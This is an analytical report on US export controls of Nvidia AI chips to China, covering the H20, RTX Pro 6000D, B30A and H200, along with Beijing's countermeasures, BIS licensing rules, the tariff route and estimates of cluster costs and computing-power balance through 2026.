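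Much of the dispute depends on what Chinese companies would have used without the H20. Most H20s would have added to China's computing capacity, because Huawei's output was a small fraction of Nvidia's, by McGuire's estimate, and US rules restricted the memory that Chinese chip makers could import. If every H20 had instead replaced a Huawei chip of similar capacity, the sales would have kept developers on CUDA and given China little extra computing. The case for selling H20s to keep developers on CUDA rests on a slower effect that is harder to measure. It also depends on Chinese developers staying with Nvidia if the US government let them, and in the summer of 2025 their own government began to push them away.

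### Beijing's response

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a system. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely.

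The regulator's statement named no experts and gave no technical evidence. The lawmakers' proposals are some evidence that the H20 did not already report its location, since there would have been less reason to require this by law if every chip did it. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control, and explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The worry about future chips was more reasonable, because Nvidia itself has told investors that a legal requirement for tracking or remote shutdown could create security weaknesses.

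The summons made buyers cautious, though it did not ban the H20. In its August 2025 report Nvidia wrote that the government's public questions were discouraging customers, and it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. The company was more direct in later filings, writing in 2026 that the Chinese government had "restricted" the licensed sales and that Nvidia had been unable to sell its H20 stock. It also wrote that the government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, including those designed to comply with US export rules.

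On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator said Nvidia had unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products, which Nvidia had degraded to obey US law. If the finding stands, China will have grounds to punish Nvidia for selling any chip degraded to meet US export rules.

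Nvidia also described a Chinese plan for data centres that endorses standards for a chip's computing speed per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. The H20 would do badly on both because Nvidia cut its computing speed to meet the US limits. It performs about 0.7 trillion FP8 operations per second per watt, against 2.8 trillion for the H100, and about an eighth as many operations as the H100 for each byte it can read from memory. Chips built to the October 2023 US limits could not easily meet the standards if China enforced minimums close to an unrestricted chip's values.

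The Chinese government's broader motives must be inferred. Protecting Chinese chip makers is the best supported, since Nvidia reports that officials steered customers towards them. The government probably also wanted reliable supply. In April Washington had cut off the H20 without warning buyers, even though the chip complied with its published rules, and a company that built its services around the H20 had to expect that this could happen again. Beijing may also have been holding out for a better chip. Washington's approval of the much faster H200 in December fits that explanation, but China then restricted purchases of the H200 too.

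For a Chinese developer, the situation in late 2025 was much the same as under the April ban. Because US law again allowed licensed sales, the penalty formula would still give a favourable figure for decode on an H20. But only about 5,000 chips had been delivered, so hardly anyone could buy one at that price. Beijing also acted against the RTX Pro 6000D, the next chip Nvidia made for China.

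## Two Blackwell chips made for China: the RTX Pro 6000D and the B30A

In 2025 Nvidia designed two chips for China from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The RTX Pro 6000D was a server card with ordinary graphics memory and no fast links to other cards. Nvidia began shipping it in mid-September, and the same week the Chinese government told large companies to stop buying it. The B30A was half of a B300, the frontier chip at the time, at a little under half the price. It never went on sale because the US government refused to allow it. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a training cluster of B30As would have cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. A cluster of H20s had cost more than three times as much as an equally powerful cluster of H100s.

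### Why the RTX Pro 6000D used graphics memory

Nvidia's statement to investors described the limits in the April 2025 notice only by reference to the H20. Intel, which also sells AI chips, gave its Chinese clients exact figures, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025). A chip needed a licence if its memory bandwidth reached 1,400 GB/s, its input/output bandwidth reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two together reached 1,700 GB/s. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s.

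Nvidia first considered cutting down the H20 further, as Mo and Potkin (2025) reported in *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China*, but Huang said that the Hopper design had no room for more changes under the new limits. Memory bandwidth may be the reason. Two of the H20's six memory stacks supply about 1,340 GB/s, and a third would have exceeded the limit, so a compliant H20 would have had 32 GB of memory instead of 96. The newer stacks on the B300 supply about 1,000 GB/s and 36 GB each, so only one would have fitted within the limit.

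Graphics memory, or GDDR, consists of separate chips mounted around the processor on the circuit board. The RTX Pro 6000D has 84 GB of it. GDDR is slower than HBM but holds more data for a given bandwidth. It is also cheaper, partly because it does not need CoWoS, the scarce packaging process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join processors to HBM. Buyers pay for HBM to get bandwidth, and the April limits stopped Nvidia from offering them much bandwidth.

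Reports disagree about the card's memory bandwidth. CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) gives 1,398 GB/s, just under the limit, while Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives 1,570 GB/s, well over it. The lower figure is almost certainly right. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* describes a memory connection 448 bits wide, seven eighths of the standard card's 512. Nvidia's data sheet *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) lists 1,597 GB/s for the standard server card, and seven eighths of that is 1,397 GB/s. Club386 seems to have based its figure on the workstation version, which has faster memory.

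Nvidia did not publish the card's speed at AI arithmetic. The teardown found 17 percent fewer general-purpose cores than on the standard card and a clock about 7 percent slower, which together would cut its speed by 22 percent. The standard card's data sheet lists 4,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. Even if half of that comes from skipping zeros, the standard card's TPP is 8,000, and 22 percent less is about 6,200, still above the October 2023 limit of 4,800. So if the China card needed no licence, Nvidia must have cut its speed further, probably by slowing the circuits that multiply matrices.

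### Weak demand and Beijing's order

The RTX Pro 6000D cost about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. Two people involved in purchasing talks called it expensive for what it did, CP24 reported, and some large companies chose not to order it. In tests of samples, it was slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US bans from export to China. Grey-market sellers in China offered the RTX 5090 for less than half the 6000D's price.

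For decode, the H20 was also better value. The RTX Pro 6000D, at $7,000, cost about $5.00 per GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with $2.50 to $3.00 for an H20 at $10,000 to $12,000. It was cheaper by this measure than the frontier chip, the B300, which costs about $6.60 per GB/s at $53,000. But it takes almost six RTX Pro 6000Ds to match the bandwidth of one B300, and they are hard to use together.

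The RTX Pro 6000D's drawback is that it lacks NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* explains that the cards have to exchange data over PCIe or a network instead. The fastest PCIe connection on such cards carries about a seventh as much data as the H20's NVLink. This hardly matters for a model that fits on one card, but DeepSeek's R1 needs 671 GB. Eight cards hold 672 GB, which leaves 1 GB for all the users' conversations, so an operator would have to use more than eight cards or compress the model's weights. The limits Intel described would have allowed the card a slow NVLink but not the H20's 900 GB/s, because its 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth leaves about 300 GB/s for everything else.

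Analysts had expected large sales of the RTX Pro 6000D. JPMorgan forecast that Nvidia would produce 1.5 million of the cards in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected 2 million. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several Chinese companies had planned to buy tens of thousands before the Cyberspace Administration of China told them to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. The Financial Times first reported that this instruction covered all of Nvidia's AI chips but then dropped the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

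Pressure from Beijing probably contributed to the weak demand for the RTX Pro 6000D, and Tom's Hardware suggests it was the real reason. But *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the same companies still wanted the H20 and the B30A, so the RTX Pro 6000D's poor value must have mattered too.

Beijing reportedly reasoned that processors from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon now matched the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell in China (McKay, in *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*). This is plausible for the RTX Pro 6000D, since Huawei's Ascend 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, more than twice that of Nvidia's card. But the Chinese chips were scarce, so a company that cancelled an Nvidia order could not necessarily buy them instead.

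### The B30A

The first report of the B30A appeared in August 2025, and everything known about it comes from unnamed sources. A B300 contains two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks and kept NVLink, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025). Tom's Hardware noted an earlier rumour of a very similar chip for the general market, the B300A, so Nvidia may have had commercial reasons to make a half-size Blackwell regardless of the export rules.

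| | B300 | B30A, as reported | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 operations per second | 4,500 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory | 288 GB | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Price | $53,000 | about $22,500 | up to $12,000 |
| Price per trillion FP8 operations per second | $11.80 | $10.00 | $40.50 |
| Price per GB/s of memory bandwidth | $6.60 | $5.60 | $3.00 |

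At these prices, the B30A would have been slightly better value than the B300 on both measures, counting only the chips. The H20 would have remained much cheaper for decode limited by memory bandwidth. The B30A would have cost a quarter as much as the H20 for the same training speed.

One of BNN Bloomberg's sources expected the B30A to be up to six times as powerful as the H20, whereas the Institute for Progress says more than twelve times. The higher figure is the ratio of the two chips' TPP, which counts the B30A's FP4 speed. In FP8, the B30A is 7.6 times as fast as the H20.

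### Why halving a chip barely changes the cost

Two B30As contain the same number of dies and memory stacks as one B300, so a buyer can match the total speed, memory and memory bandwidth of 1,000 B300s with 2,000 B30As. The B30As cost less, $45 million instead of $53 million, but the buyer pays more for everything else needed to run them.

The Institute for Progress worked out this extra cost in three steps:

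- **Servers.** Processors, cases and power supplies cost nearly the same whichever chips go into a server. An eight-chip H200 server costs about 10 times as much as one H200, but an H20 server costs about 13 times as much as one H20. The institute applied these multiples to the B300 and the B30A and got $530,000 and $293,000. Two B30A servers therefore cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.
- **Networking.** Costs double along with the number of chips.
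- **Energy.** The institute assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers use about 0.8 times as much energy.

Weighted by their usual shares of a cluster's cost, the three give:

0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

The result is a penalty of 24 percent, which the institute rounds to about 20. The energy figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from comparing H20 and H200 servers. The H20 uses little power because Nvidia turned off most of its arithmetic capacity, while a B30A would have run at full speed. If two B30A servers used as much energy as one B300 server, the penalty would be 26 percent. The networking estimate may be too high, since a chip with half the speed produces roughly half the traffic and two of them could perhaps share a connection.

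The same shares show how far a manufacturer could take this. Suppose Nvidia divides a chip into *n* equal parts, and the cost of servers and energy stays the same for each unit of computing. Only networking then becomes more expensive:

penalty = 0.19 × (*n* − 1)

| Parts per B300 | TPP of each part | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 19% |
| 4 | 13,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 4,500 | 209% |

Splitting the chip into twelve parts would be enough to bring each part under the TPP limit of 4,800. Networking would then triple the cost of a cluster, unless the parts shared connections. BIS had already closed this route with its performance density test.

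A cap on the performance of each chip therefore raises costs only if the less powerful chip is also worse value or hard to link to other chips. The H20 was poor value for training and the RTX Pro 6000D was hard to link, but the B30A had neither weakness. In August 2025 Trump had said he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off, but halving a chip's performance barely raises a large buyer's costs if the price also halves.

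Halving the chip would have mattered more for inference with large mixture-of-experts models, because 72 B30As joined by NVLink would have had only half the speed and memory of 72 B300s. A quota on the number of chips would also have had more effect, since 100,000 B30As provide only as much computing as 50,000 B300s.

### The forecast for total computing power

If Chinese companies could build clusters at almost the American price, the main remaining limit would be how many chips they could buy. The Institute for Progress forecast how B30A sales would change the amount of new computing power each country obtained in 2026. It assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that the United States would get three quarters of the American chips not sold to China, and its allies the rest. Without exports or smuggling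 to China, the United States would get 5.17 million B300 equivalents, 31 times China's 167,000.

The other results depend on how many chips China buys and whether manufacturers can make extra chips for China or must divert them from other customers.

| Scenario for 2026 | US lead if makers add output | US lead if makers divert chips |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
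| No exports, smuggling of 4% of output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Large sales by all US chip makers | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

The figure in the first row is partly due to measuring by TPP. When the Institute for Progress repeated the forecast in December using FP8 speeds, the lead without exports or smuggling was 21-fold. The last row is an extreme case, as the institute acknowledges, because companies such as Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips instead of selling them.

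More importantly, the forecast assumes Beijing would have let companies buy B30As in large numbers, even though it had just told them to cancel orders for a weaker Nvidia chip. The institute expected such restrictions to end soon because Chinese manufacturers could not meet demand. McGuire thinks China almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If both are right, China would have bought the B30A, but the sales figures in the table are still assumptions.

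### The case for selling and Trump's refusal

Nvidia argued, as it had for the H20, that sales would keep Chinese developers on its software and away from Huawei's. Huang also said the company needed access to China to pay for research in the United States, and estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia if the company could offer competitive products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the software argument more bluntly in July, saying in defense of H20 sales that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune (2025)).

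The argument is somewhat stronger for the B30A than for the H20, because a chip that is good for training might also keep model developers on Nvidia's software. But as with the H20, Huawei made too few chips for most of Nvidia's sales to replace Huawei's. The Institute for Progress also expected Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese manufacturers regardless of what Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

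In October 2025, Trump was ready to offer Blackwell chips to China at his meeting with President Xi in exchange for relief from Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Keegan in *Trump’s deal offering top Nvidia chips to China was nixed*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick opposed the idea. Rubio and other officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres, according to the Journal's text on Magzter. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell (Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025)).

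Trump wanted to keep the best chips for the United States alone, and he gave his own reason in a television interview broadcast on 2 November. When the interviewer suggested that China would win the AI race with Nvidia's most advanced chips, he replied that it would not necessarily win but "would certainly have an equal advantage" (Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025)). He did not mention the B30A, and he had not ruled out selling a less capable Blackwell (Alper's *Trump says China, other countries can't have Nvidia's top AI chips* (2025)). But if a B30A cluster cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster, his objection applied to the B30A almost as much as to the B300. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected to selling China any version of Blackwell and compared such a sale to giving Iran weapons-grade uranium.

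Four days after the interview, The Information reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit B30A sales. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia had already given samples of the chip to several Chinese customers. Pakistan Today's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips* adds that Nvidia was changing the design in the hope that the administration would reconsider. Huang had said in late October that Nvidia had not applied for licences to sell to China, because Beijing did not want the company there.

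## The H200: an unmodified chip approved for China

In December 2025, a month after refusing to let Nvidia sell the B30A in China, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell the H200 there. Nvidia had sold the H200 in the United States since 2024 and did not modify it for Chinese buyers. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally fast cluster of B300s. But Beijing let few H200s into the country, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November 2026.

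### What Washington approved

The H200 combines the H100's processor with more and newer memory. It computes at the same speed as the H100, but its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s instead of 3,350 GB/s, and it holds 141 GB instead of 80 GB. Nvidia reports that it runs language models up to twice as fast as the H100. The extra bandwidth explains only part of that gain, and the rest comes from the extra capacity. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at one byte per weight. That leaves 10 GB for users' key-value caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200, so the H200 can serve many more users at once.

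Compared with the H20, the H200 has the same NVLink speed, 20 percent more memory bandwidth and 6.7 times the computing speed. It also outperformed any chip made in China. According to the Institute for Progress, it has 32 percent more computing speed and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, or 16 and 32 percent more per dollar. On these specifications, a company that could buy as many Huawei chips as it wanted would have gained only moderately from the H200, but Huawei's chips were scarce, and the institute describes their software as prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix.

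Trump had said he wanted to keep the most advanced chips for the United States, and by late 2025 the H200 was no longer one of them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision to approve the H200 for China followed Trump's summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang.

### Limits drawn around existing chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

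| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B30A, as reported | 27,000 | 4,000 GB/s | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The MI325X is under the TPP limit by less than half a percent, so BIS almost certainly chose 21,000 to allow it. The H200 is about 25 percent below the limits on both measures. Both chips existed before BIS set these limits, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed chips to fit limits BIS had already set.

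The H200 still needs a licence because the older TPP limit of 4,800 remains in place. The new rule also made memory bandwidth a published criterion for processors. Until then, Washington had restricted bandwidth only through notices to individual companies. The rule sets no limit on links between chips, but the exporter has to report their speed.

The B30A exceeds the TPP limit only because of its speed in FP4. In FP8, it would have done 2,250 trillion operations per second, just 14 percent more than the H200, for a TPP of 18,000. If Nvidia lowered only the chip's FP4 speed, by 23 percent, the chip would meet both limits and still train models in FP8 as fast as before.

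### Why a new chip for China would not qualify

Another part of the rule is an obstacle to such a redesign. According to the rule's summary, case-by-case review covers only chips that were "commercially available in the United States" when BIS published the rule. Under that reading, no chip launched after 15 January 2026 could qualify.

The binding text of the regulation does not include that condition. It limits a chip's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, to half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The US total counts shipments of "the same" chip from the first one through the day of the application, so a chip that Nvidia has never sold in the United States has a quota of zero.

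A manufacturer can't avoid this by treating a China-specific chip as a version of an American one. The Bureau of Industry and Security identifies each chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, and the applicant has to explain any change in these specifications since launch. An H200 with lower interconnect bandwidth would apparently count as a new chip with no American sales.

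The two versions of the condition would have different effects on a chip designed later for both markets. If Nvidia sold 200,000 of the modified B30As in the United States, it could apply to send 100,000 to China under the binding text, but could send none under the summary. The text of a regulation normally takes precedence over its summary, but BIS could still refuse the licences because case-by-case review gives it discretion. Nvidia built the A800, H800 and H20 to fit the limits and sold them only in China. Under either version, that approach no longer works for chips that need this kind of licence.

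### Supply and screening

The rule also requires an exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, including more powerful models, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

That is hard to promise for newly made H200s. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and the Institute for Progress notes that both need the same type of HBM and similar packaging. As long as these are scarce, nearly every new H200 uses materials or capacity that could have gone into a Blackwell. The certificate on diversion mentions only foundry capacity, which is the capacity to make processors, so it doesn't clearly cover memory. H200s already in stock would raise neither problem.

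The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must rule out military users, describe the physical security of the buyer's data centre and list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, a cloud company may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to any user not named in the application. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from using licensed H200s to train a model that anyone can download, though the rule doesn't mention openly released models. The rule relies largely on information that the exporter gets from the buyer.

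### The route through the United States and the 25 percent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips for China first had to be shipped to the United States because case-by-case review applies only to exports from American territory. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment inside the United States.

The United States charges a 25 percent import tariff when the chips enter the country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the detour as a way to collect this tariff. That is plausible, since a laboratory in Taiwan could have measured the chips just as well. An import tax also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes more easily than the 15 percent share of H20 revenue did. A critic could still object that the tariff works as an export tax,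 since the chips enter the country only because the licensing policy requires it.

If a B300 costs $53,000, the Institute for Progress's rental prices imply that an H200 costs about $30,000. If customs officers value the chip at that price, the tariff is $7,500, and a buyer who bears all of it pays $37,500, or 25 percent more. A 25 percent share of revenue would have added up to 33 percent, by the formula used for the H20. The tariff would add less if Nvidia absorbed part of it, or if the declared value were below the final price, for example because one Nvidia subsidiary had imported the chips from another at a lower price.

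### What an H200 cluster costs for training

The Institute for Progress compares eight-chip servers by their median cloud rental prices.

| | B300 server | H200 server |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 operations per second | 36,000 trillion | 16,000 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 64 TB/s | 38.4 TB/s |
| Rental price per hour | $41.24 | $22.58 |
| Maximum power | 15.1 kW | 10.2 kW |

To match the FP8 speed of one B300 server, a buyer needs 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. The three parts of the cluster's cost then change as follows:

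- **Servers:** 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 ≈ 1.23 times as much
- **Networking:** 2.25 times as much
- **Energy:** 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 ≈ 1.52 times as much

With the institute's shares of 71, 19 and 10 percent, the whole cluster costs:

0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45

This is a penalty of 45 percent, while the institute gives "around 50%". Part of the difference comes from rounding, since the H200 server's exact speed of 15,832 trillion operations per second gives 47 percent. The institute also allows for the extra layers of network switches that using more chips can require, which the simple calculation leaves out.

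More than half of the extra cost comes from networking. The servers would cost 23 percent more, which would add about 16 percent to the original cluster's total cost, and the additional network connections would add another 24 percent.

The same method gives very different results for other uses of the chips:

| Relative to a B300 cluster | Training in FP8 | Training at full FP4 speed | Decode limited by memory bandwidth |
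|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers needed per B300 server | 2.25 | 6.75 | 1.67 |
| Server cost | 1.23 | 3.70 | 0.91 |
| Whole cluster | 1.45 | 4.36 | 1.08 |
| Penalty | 45% | 336% | 8% |

In the FP4 column, the American developer uses FP4, the B300's fastest format, while the H200 still uses FP8 because it has no FP4 arithmetic. The institute calculates that an H200 cluster delivers about 20 percent as much computing per dollar as a B300 cluster, so the same amount of computing costs about 400 percent more.

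The FP4 case was still hypothetical when the institute published its estimate. Nvidia had trained a model in its own FP4 format without much loss of quality, but the model was small, with 12 billion weights. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers to train its openly available GPT-OSS models, but it did part of the arithmetic with more bits, so the training ran at FP8 speed. Google and Anthropic trained on other chips that did not support 4-bit training.

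The H200's penalty also depends on which American chip it is compared with. According to the institute's figures, a B200 server is as fast in FP8 as a B300 server and rents for 14 percent less. A developer who trains in FP8 and does not need the B300's extra FP4 speed could therefore buy B200s, and the H200's penalty relative to a B200 cluster is about 63 percent.

The tariff could have an effect of similar size. If Nvidia passed it on in full, the price of an H200 server would rise by about 20 percent, since the chips make up about four fifths of that price. The H200's penalty relative to the B300 would then rise from 45 to 63 percent for training, and from 8 to 21 percent for decode.

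All these figures describe the market in December 2025, but Chinese companies received almost no H200s until summer 2026. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, to several large cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The B300 was no longer the frontier chip, so the real penalty was probably higher by then.

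### From a 30-fold advantage to near parity at inference

Nvidia advertises the GB200, a system built from Blackwell chips, as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, a gap that would make the H200 nearly useless for serving users. The Institute for Progress argues that this figure combines the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for the H200, and it removes Blackwell's advantages from the comparison one at a time.

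| Step | Divide by | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's figure, per chip | | 30 times |
| Compare both chips in FP8 | 2 | 15 times |
| Give the H200 a larger NVLink group | 3.5 | 4.3 times |
| Compare per dollar instead of per chip | 2.5 | 1.7 times |

The second adjustment is doubtful. H200 systems on sale join only eight chips by NVLink, while the GB200 joins 72. The institute notes that Nvidia advertised a system joining 256 Hopper chips in 2023, and it speculates that Nvidia later disabled this ability in software and that Chinese engineers might restore it. It cites Google, which linked two groups of eight A100s, as a precedent. But a Chinese buyer could not plan a data centre around a feature that Nvidia no longer seemed to sell.

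Dividing by 2.5 may also understate the H200's disadvantage. The institute's figures show a B300 server renting for only 1.8 times as much as an H200 server. At that ratio, the remaining advantage would be 2.3 times. GB200 systems include additional processors and links, so they may cost more than B300 servers, but the institute doesn't explain the difference.

Blackwell's advantage is smaller when users are served more slowly. In Nvidia's tests, the GB200 was five times as fast per chip as the H200 when each user received only four tokens a second. After the adjustments for format and price, the same work costs the same on either chip at that speed. Few services could run that slowly, though. Industry experts told the institute that 70 to more than 200 tokens a second is normal for a leading mixture-of-experts model. They estimated that running large models of this kind on groups of eight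 H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as doing the same work on Blackwell.

The institute's overall range for inference is "1-5x", a penalty of zero to 400 percent. The lower end fits dense models and small mixture-of-experts models, whose decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Several of the best-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are large mixture-of-experts models, so companies that serve them at high speed would be nearer the upper end.

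### How many chips the forecast expected

The institute worried more about the number of chips. It forecast that if the United States sold none to China and nobody smuggled any, American companies would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2026. The lower figure assumes that American developers work in FP8, and the higher one assumes that they make full use of FP4.

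The executive summary of its report estimates that unlimited H200 sales would reduce this lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The main text gives 4.0 to 1.3 times, or 6.7 to 2.1 times if American companies use FP4. (It attaches the FP4 assumption to both ranges, evidently by mistake for 4.0 to 1.3.) Overall, the two versions differ only at the low end, which is 1.2 in the summary and 1.3 in the main text.

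Both depend on large Chinese purchases. The institute assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on Blackwell chips, apart from lower subsidies. It noted that Beijing had banned the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D but had not restricted the H200, for which China had no equivalent. Beijing restricted the H200 soon afterward.

### Licences, quotas and the chips in Hong Kong

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's BIS, had pressed his staff to process the applications faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on 14 July he told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

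The delay was mostly on the Chinese side. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that officials in Beijing had told companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, and that the total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, the government wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. This division makes sense from Beijing's point of view because Chinese chips were closer to adequate for running models than for training them, and developers who train on Nvidia chips can still adapt the finished model to run on Huawei's.

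ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten thousand H200s are about five times as fast as the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3, so even these small deliveries were useful for training. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

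US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a buyer there could qualify for case-by-case review. The January rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, such as a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. That is three times as many Hopper chips as xAI's Colossus cluster had in mid-2025. Nvidia would have had to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to US customers for exports on this scale to stay within the American quota.

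The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be about 80,000 H200s at that price. Kessler had described exports before mid-July as minimal. Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong without yet recording them as sold, other traders may have brought some of them there, or the stockpile figure may be wrong. The revenue figure is more reliable, and it fits reports that several companies received about 10,000 chips each.

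Licensed sales of 80,000 H200s barely affected the balance of computing power that the Institute for Progress had tried to forecast. Measured by FP8 speed, those chips equal about 35,000 B300s, less than 1 percent of what the institute expected American companies to obtain in 2026.

By the end of October, a seller on China's unofficial market was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. By the institute's method, a training cluster of H200s at that price would cost more than three times as much as an equally fast B300 cluster bought in the United States. Blackwell servers, which the US still banned from export to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. If these also held eight chips, they were 2.25 times as fast in FP8 as the H200 servers for over three times the price, so the H200 remained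 the cheaper way to train in that format.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The company's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

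Nvidia could easily afford to stop, because the $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter. The tariff could have cost Nvidia up to $600 million of the $2.4 billion if it applied to the full sale price and Nvidia had to pay all of it. Continuing would also have meant using scarce memory and packaging for a chip that Beijing was mostly keeping out.

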